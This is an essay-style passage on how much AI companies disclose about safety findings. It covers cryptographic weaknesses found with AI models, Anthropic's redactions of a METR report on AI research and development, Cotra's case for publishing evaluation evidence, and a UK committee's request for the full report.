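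They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both companies planned to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. They also tightened security around their most capable models and strengthened the safeguards meant to stop models from helping people develop new attacks.

Anthropic had disclosed far more about earlier, less dangerous discoveries. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company evidently gave less detail when readers could do more immediate harm with it.

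The December statement could be vague and still useful, because a bank can move to safer standards without understanding the attack. The danger will also shrink as more organisations move, so the companies may be able to publish the details one day. But nobody can install a similar defence against AI agents gaining a capability they still lack.

Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses probably won't last long either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they warned in the statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies could therefore expect secrecy only to give defenders some time. Anyone withholding a capability gap from AI developers should expect the same and have a plan for using that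 time.

Partial disclosure can also alarm people. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their message. It is hard to tell how much of the alarm came from missing details rather than from the contradictions. But an author who says she knows what general agents lack and won't reveal it should expect people to guess, and some may invest in wrong guesses.

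### What outside researchers lose

Secrecy hinders safety researchers outside AI companies. They can't repeat an experiment they haven't seen or tell whether a company's explanation for a result is right. A researcher who wants to know how quickly tests of AI will go out of date, for instance, would need the forecasts and bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. Scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators often have to make difficult judgements. If readers can see the evidence, they can reach their own view and notice when an evaluator has been careless or too friendly to the company. Outside scientists also stand to gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, so she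 thinks involving them would lead to safety standards that balance safety and speed differently.

Companies' own safety teams also lose information when rivals don't publish. Cotra often talks to researchers who read rival companies' publications to learn how those companies train and monitor their models. She says that private sharing between competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, and that earlier attempts at a private programme struggled greatly. This weakens the case for private sharing as a substitute for publication, at least among companies.

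Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. She wants companies to describe their safety methods in enough detail for competitors to reproduce them, while Anthropic's redactions were meant to stop competitors from reproducing its progress in capabilities. Both aims are possible when the two kinds of information are separate, but they conflict when a company's main safety problem is how fast its models are improving, because evidence about that danger is also evidence about how to improve models faster. Cotra accepts that evaluators have to allow for trade secrets. In an earlier METR investigation, she and her colleagues published their methods but not their prompts or code.

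Legislators face the same difficulty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. To enforce it, a government would have to measure how fast AI was improving and how much of that improvement AI had caused, but METR's most informative evidence on both questions is hidden.

### Who controls the redactions

In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

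Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning made him more concerned that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz considered the redactions an acceptable trade-off for getting the report at all, but thought Congress should see the complete version.

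The refusal still doesn't show which of its two reasons mattered more to Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, also gave both reasons when he defended the redactions, according to Brinsa. The companies shared their cryptographic findings with the US government, so they can confide in public officials. But those findings were about flaws in other people's systems and revealed much less about how to build a better model.

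A company's safety reason for withholding information can be true even if it also has a commercial motive, but the company gains from exaggerating that reason and will tend to withhold too much. It may also withhold the wrong things. For example, it might keep its spending plans secret because they are commercially valuable, though they would be useless to an engineer, and publish hazardous details of a cheap, neglected improvement because it doesn't plan to use them.

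Giving evaluators the final say over redactions would remove this conflict of interest, but companies might then show them less. METR learned as much as it did partly because Anthropic knew it could keep the details private. As a smaller change, the company could label each redaction with its reason, such as to prevent attacks, to avoid speeding up progress elsewhere or to protect its business, and set a date for reviewing it. The evaluators, having read the hidden text, could then say publicly which labels they disagreed with.
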